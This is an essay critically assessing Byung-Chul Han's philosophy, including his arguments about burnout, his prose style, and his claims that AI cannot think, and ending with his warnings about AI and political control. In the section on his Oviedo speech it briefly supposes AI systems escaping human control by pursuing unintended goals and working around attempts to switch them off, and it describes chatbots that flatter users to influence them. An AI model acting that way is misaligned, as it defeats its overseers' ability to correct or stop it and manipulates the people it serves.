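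Han prefers to point to depression and burnout, which he treats as signs that freedom has turned into compulsion. This opens his argument to evidence, some of which goes against him. Zamora Bonilla notes that the worldwide suicide rate fell from 16 per 100,000 in the early 1990s to 10 in 2017. China's fell from 21 to 7, while South Korea's more than doubled from about 11. He suspects that Han has generalised from the country Han grew up in, and Han did tell Armada that Korea had the highest suicide rate in the world. These figures don't refute Han, since suicide depends on many other things and is a poor measure of burnout, but they do make it hard to speak of an epidemic of despair across the whole neoliberal world.

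### Philosophy or slogan

Critics disagree about whether Han's compressed style leaves room for an argument. In December 2025, two months after the Oviedo ceremony, Iván Darío Ávila Gaitán attacked him in El Diplo, the Colombian edition of Le Monde diplomatique, under a title that means "A prize for philosophy without philosophising". The following October, the paper published a reply by Juan David Almeyda Sarmiento, *Byung-Chul Han no tiene la culpa (de que lo queramos tanto)* (2026). Almeyda Sarmiento argues that Han's books describe the present but also contain a project of resistance to the powers he analyses. He also objects to the label "populariser", which he thinks critics use to separate supposedly true philosophers from the rest.

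Zamora Bonilla makes the more detailed case against Han. He says the books contain almost no argument, just one short, brilliant sentence after another, and that few people would notice if someone shuffled the chapters of ten of them into new volumes. Elmore approves of the same feature, saying the books "think in movements rather than arguments". A defence in La Nación, *Byung-Chul Han: ¿simple best seller o filósofo clave?* (2025), holds that Han's ideas seem obvious only because so many commentators have repeated them without crediting him. That may be true, but their influence doesn't show that the ideas are well supported.

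Sánchez Lorda's judgement is the fairest. She praises Han's clarity and choice of examples, but objects that he never says which model of democracy he is defending, offers no empirical evidence and treats users as passive victims. The four steps above support her reading. Han has an argument, but readers must assemble it from several interviews, and his short sentences leave out the qualifications that would make it defensible.

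Han is unapologetic about the lack of evidence. When Armada asked whether a philosopher has to have experienced what he writes about, Han answered that he had written a great deal about smartphones without having one. He said that people can see things more clearly through imagination than through direct experience. Imagination can help him decide what to look for, but he can't use it to find out how many people feel as he imagines they do.

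### Inactivity, rituals and attention

Han said in Barcelona that he had no concrete solutions and that the system might collapse by itself. But he does want people to recover free time, by which he means standing still with nothing productive to do. He counts rest that only prepares people for more work, such as a weekend spent recovering for Monday, as part of the job. When Armada quoted the Austrian writer Peter Handke's line that tiredness teaches people less what to do than what to leave undone, and asked whether a political project could come out of it, Han said "perhaps."

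Han follows this advice himself. For three years he kept what he called a secret garden, doing everything by hand, and he valued the weight and smell of the soil because a screen has neither. Elmore describes him starting most mornings by playing Bach on a Steinway grand and walking between the piano and his desk some twenty times a day. Few people can arrange their mornings like this, and somebody who works two jobs to pay the rent has little time for contemplation. The title of Aguilera (2026), *Byung Chul Han y el privilegio de la contemplación*, aptly calls it a privilege. Aguilera credits Han with naming the symptoms of the age but asks what his explanation leaves out.

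This objection applies less to Han's remedies for communities. *Inteligencia Artificial y Erosión de los Vínculos Comunitarios* (2025), a study of his thought, lists festivals and religion alongside silence, delay and contemplation. In Oviedo he cited Alexis de Tocqueville, the French observer of American democracy, who held that democracy needs the habits and virtues of citizens as well as elections and institutions. Han put respect first among these virtues and complained that people now declare anyone who disagrees with them an enemy. Anadolu Ajansı reports that in Barcelona in November 2026 he proposed an "architecture of the soul" to recover meaning and human bonds.

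These proposals are vague, but shared rituals have a practical advantage that Han doesn't mention. An employee who is alone in ignoring her messages at eleven at night may fall behind, but she misses nothing on a holiday that the whole office keeps. The students who would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok wanted much the same thing. Han says little about how people who have lost their common holidays might agree on new ones.

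## What Han says about artificial intelligence

Han's best-known remarks on artificial intelligence predate the systems most people now mean by the term. In Barcelona in 2018, he said that big data makes thinking superfluous. In his October 2021 answers to El País, he said that big data yields only correlation and that AI does not think or get goosebumps. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought AI into everyday use, in November 2022.

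He has said little about AI since then. No well-known interview in German, Spanish, Italian or Korean has him discussing ChatGPT by name, though he has given enough interviews that one may exist. His essay *the idiots revolution*, in the autumn and winter 2023 issue of the Paris art and fashion magazine Purple, opens with a line about goosebumps that had already appeared in his 2021 book *Non-things*, so at least that line was not a response to ChatGPT. Briefly's digest of his October 2025 El País interview mentions his pianos, his garden and the decline of handwriting, but not AI. That leaves a few sentences on AI in the speech he gave in Oviedo the same day.

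Han's 2021 remarks contain two separate arguments, though people often quote them as a single thought. Progress in AI since then has greatly weakened the argument about correlation but has hardly affected the one about goosebumps.

### Correlation without understanding

In *Psychopolitics* and again in *Non-things*, Han takes from Hegel a ranking of kinds of knowledge. Correlation, knowing that two things tend to occur together, is the lowest. For example, a lender's software may find that applicants who type their names in capitals default more often, and rate them lower for it, although nobody knows why capitals should matter. Knowing that A causes B is better. The highest kind is what Hegel calls the concept, which includes both A and B and makes clear why they belong together. A system that has only correlations lacks this explanation, so in Han's view it understands nothing.

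Han developed this argument to counter the enthusiasm for big data. In 2008 Chris Anderson, then editor of Wired, had argued that with enough data, scientists could rely on correlations and do without theories. Han has a good case against Anderson, since the lender's rule stops working as soon as applicants hear about it and stop typing in capitals. But Han's description never fitted all of AI, even in 2021, because a chess program that searches through possible continuations is doing something other than finding correlations.

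It fits much less well now. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two of them is one of the most common jobs a computer does. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps for two grids of n by n numbers. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a faster one, and over the following decades others lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. Many researchers expected the true limit to be 2. Andreas Maier (November 2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that month that the limit is exactly 9/4. For grids a thousand numbers wide, an exponent of 9/4 means fewer than six million steps instead of the schoolbook method's billion, leaving aside constant factors that matter a good deal in practice.

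The proof gives a faster method and shows that no method can have a lower exponent. The second part is harder for Han to explain, because it covers every possible method, including those nobody has written down, and no stock of examples could contain that. The model can't have got there by absorbing the majority opinion from its training text either, because the majority leaned towards an exponent of 2. And a proof consists of reasons why something must be so, which Han says correlation lacks.

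Statistical regularities play a large part in a model's training, but this doesn't show that everything the model produces is correlation. How engineers built a system doesn't settle what it can do. Brain cells strengthen their connections when they fire together, and we don't conclude from this that people can only correlate.

Han could make a better reply by borrowing from the American philosopher John Searle, who in 1980 imagined a man locked in a room with a rulebook for answering questions in Chinese. The man knows no Chinese, but his answers are so good that people outside think he speaks it. OpenAI's model might likewise produce correct proofs without understanding any of them. But then we could no longer predict any of the model's failures from its lack of understanding, and the remark about correlation would no longer explain what is missing.

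*Non-things* also claims that AI only picks among options given in advance and never breaks into unknown territory. The title of the Purple essay echoes a related idea in the book, that a real thinker is an "idiot", someone who steps outside what everybody knows, and that AI is too intelligent to be one. Arriving at 9/4 when the experts favoured 2 largely fits this definition of idiocy.

### Goosebumps

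Han opens the Purple essay by calling thinking "a decidedly analogue process". He writes that the world grips thinking emotionally before thinking puts the world into concepts, and that "the first thought image is goosebumps". He argues that AI lacks the capacity to be moved, which data and information cannot reach, and that this alone makes it unable to think. He adds that thinking starts from a whole that comes before concepts, and only then turns to individual objects and facts.

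The background is Heidegger's account of mood, the subject of Han's dissertation. For Heidegger, a mood determines how a scene makes sense, so it is more than a private feeling added to a neutral scene. A visitor who walks into a kitchen after a quarrel feels the tension before noticing who isn't speaking to whom. What the visitor then looks at and wonders about depends on that feeling.

The matrix proof doesn't refute Han's argument, and further proofs wouldn't either. He defines thinking by how it begins, and a finished result, however good, doesn't show whether anything gripped the system that produced it. But his argument also predicts nothing about what AI will be able to do. Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher who also drew on Heidegger, left his view more open to embarrassment. He was dismissive of early chess programs, and in 1967 he lost a game to one.

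Han still has to show that thinking requires emotion, rather than merely beginning with it in humans. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio describes a patient, whom he calls Elliot, who felt very little after surgery for a brain tumour. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests and could list sensible ways of handling social problems, but he could no longer manage his own life and might spend an afternoon deciding how to sort some documents. This supports Han's view that people rely on feeling to judge what deserves their attention. But Elliot could still solve the test problems, which suggests that he could think with very little emotion.

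Han must also show that a machine can't be moved, which he asserts without much argument. The word "analogue" doesn't support this claim, because the analogue computers of the mid-twentieth century worked with continuously varying voltages and presumably weren't moved by anything. Nerve cells, meanwhile, signal in all-or-nothing pulses. So the difference must lie in something else about living bodies, which he would need to identify. Literal goosebumps can't be enough, because a frightened cat gets them too.

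A chatbot can describe being moved because it learned from the writings of people who were, so its description is little evidence either way about whether it feels anything. Han may well be right that today's systems feel nothing, but in the essay he writes "incapable", which is a much stronger claim.

According to Briefly, Han argued in Oviedo in October 2025 that thinking and good poetry require work with the hands. If he meant this literally, Stephen Hawking is a counterexample, since he worked on black holes for decades after losing the use of his hands. Perhaps Han meant only that people learn what is worth thinking about by handling materials that resist them. That would fit his complaint that data offers no resistance, but he would then have to consider robots, which also handle materials.

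Even if Han is right on every point, an engineer can use the faster multiplication method even if the system that found it felt no shiver. Han could reply that the loss lies in the choice of problem. Researchers worked on the exponent for half a century because the question fascinated them, and a system that nothing fascinates has no reason of its own to prefer that question to a dull one.

### Basic income and computer games

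In the same 2021 answers to El País, Han predicted mass unemployment and a future in which people live on a basic income (a regular state payment to everyone, whether they work or not) and pass the time with computer games. This is a modern version of "bread and circuses", the poet Juvenal's complaint about how Rome's rulers kept the people quiet.

The forecast is hard to reconcile with the correlation argument. If AI registers only what tends to occur together and understands nothing, it seems unlikely to take over most people's work. Han could hold both views if he believed that most jobs require no understanding, but he doesn't defend that bleak view. The forecast also differs from his account of the present achievement society, in which people work themselves to exhaustion, because the gamers he predicts would have no jobs. He may see their unemployment as the next stage, but he doesn't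 explain how the achievement society would lead to it.

Han gave no date or unemployment rate, so his forecast can't strictly be proven wrong. American productivity figures from late 2026 show no sign of it. If firms were replacing workers on a large scale while producing as much as before, output per hour would rise sharply. *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, November 2026) puts the rise over the previous year at the low end of the range for the past two years. But output per hour doesn't measure employment, and an average can hide heavy losses in particular trades or among people looking for their first job. The systems of 2026 can also do far more than those of 2021, so Han may be early.

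More worryingly, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of American gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (International Business Times, December 2026). 2026 is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which that share is below half. AI is only one possible cause. But workers' share of income can shrink while they keep their jobs, and Han's image of idle players doesn't account for that.

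There is also little evidence that a guaranteed income makes people idle. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Eva Vivalt and colleagues (2024) studied 1,000 low-income Americans who received $1,000 a month for three years. On average, the recipients worked only an hour or two less per week than a comparison group that received $50 a month. The money supplemented wages in an economy that still had jobs, so the experiment can't show how people would live without jobs.

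If Han's future did arrive, it would involve coercion as well as seduction. People whose only income is a state payment have a reason to obey, because the state could stop paying them.

### Slaves of their own creation

Han belittled AI in 2021, but later, in Oviedo, he warned of its power. He raised the subject right after discussing smartphones and social networks, which he said could have been a means to love and friendship but are full of hatred, lies and aggression.

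Han's remarks on AI take up four sentences in La Nación. He said that he was not against artificial intelligence either, and that it could be very useful if people used it for good and humane ends. But he said that AI, too, carried an enormous risk that people would end up as slaves of their own creation, and that it could be used to manage, control and manipulate them.

None of this contradicts the claim that AI doesn't think, since a tool can be useful or dangerous without thinking.

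The passage could refer to two different dangers. One is that people use AI to control other people, as when a government scans its citizens' messages for dissent or a company times its offers to reach each customer at their weakest moments. The other is that AI systems escape human control, for instance by pursuing a goal nobody intended and working around attempts to switch them off.

Han's last sentence is about people controlling other people, since someone has to be using the AI. The phrase about slaves probably refers to dependence, in which people arrange their lives around a tool until they can no longer manage without it. On its own, the phrase sounds like a warning about runaway machines, but the word "too" links AI to the phone, which Han had just described as using its users. No one thinks phones do that intentionally. The passage doesn't rule out machines escaping control, but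 it doesn't describe a system with aims of its own.

The phrase "their own creation" also obscures the difference between the people who use AI to control others and the people they control. When a company uses AI to manipulate a customer, the customer did not create the AI and is in the company's power, not the machine's. Han's account of the smartphone also fails to make this distinction.

Han does not apply his theory of seduction to chatbots in the Oviedo passage, though it could have given him a sharper warning. A chatbot that flatters its users, remembers what they confide and is available at any hour fits his account of power through liking better than the smartphone of 2021 did. A company that wanted to influence those users would hardly need to give them orders.

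### Politics ahead of technology

Han's remedy in Oviedo was for politicians to regulate technology *de manera soberana*, "in a sovereign manner", as La Nación quotes him. He may have meant that governments should have the last word over companies, or that politicians should act with more confidence and foresight. Either way, he wants them to decide where technology is going before companies do.

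The European Union's AI Act had already been in force for more than a year when Han spoke. Since February 2025 it had banned systems that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Such manipulation is close to what he warned about. He didn't say whether he thought the ban was enough, or whether such a law leads technology or follows it.

He also did not say what the rules should require, who should enforce them or which systems they should cover. The answers depend on which danger he has in mind. A ban on manipulation would restrict how people use AI, but not what companies build. If systems might escape control, inspectors would have to test them before release, and perhaps during training. Dependence is harder to legislate against, because the product may be doing what its users ask.

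Political control of technology carries a risk that Han should recognise, since governments are among those most able to use AI to control people. In 2018 he gave the example of the Chinese state using data to decide on visas. A state with sovereign control of technology could use it against its own citizens, and he doesn't mention courts, a free press or anything else that might stop it. He does ask for ethics alongside political control, and elsewhere in the speech he argues that democracy depends on citizens' virtues. Virtuous citizens would help, but they would still need a legal way to find out what their government's systems do.

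Accepting his honorary doctorate in Barcelona in November 2026, Han repeated his Oviedo warning about technology without political control. In the remarks Anadolu Ajansı quotes, he discusses technology and digitalisation in general and does not mention AI. The warning had barely changed in thirteen months, despite major changes in AI. It is general enough to apply to nuclear power or the steam engine, so new developments give him no reason to revise it.

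The rest of the speech was about the soul. Ramon Llull University's faculties of architecture and philosophy had jointly proposed him for the degree, and he connected the two subjects. He said that architecture and the soul influence, reflect and even produce each other, and that digitalisation is speeding up the fragmentation of the soul's architecture. He thought technology was taking the soul captive and making it uniform. He stressed, by contrast, the shared narratives that make life in a community possible. He also spoke of founding a family, and thought that one of a family's basic functions is to let the soul become part of a community and put down roots there.

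This remedy differs from the one he proposed in Oviedo and suits a different danger. Close ties may well protect people from depending on a chatbot for company, but they offer less protection against a lender's scoring system or a government's surveillance, which affect people however strong those ties are.
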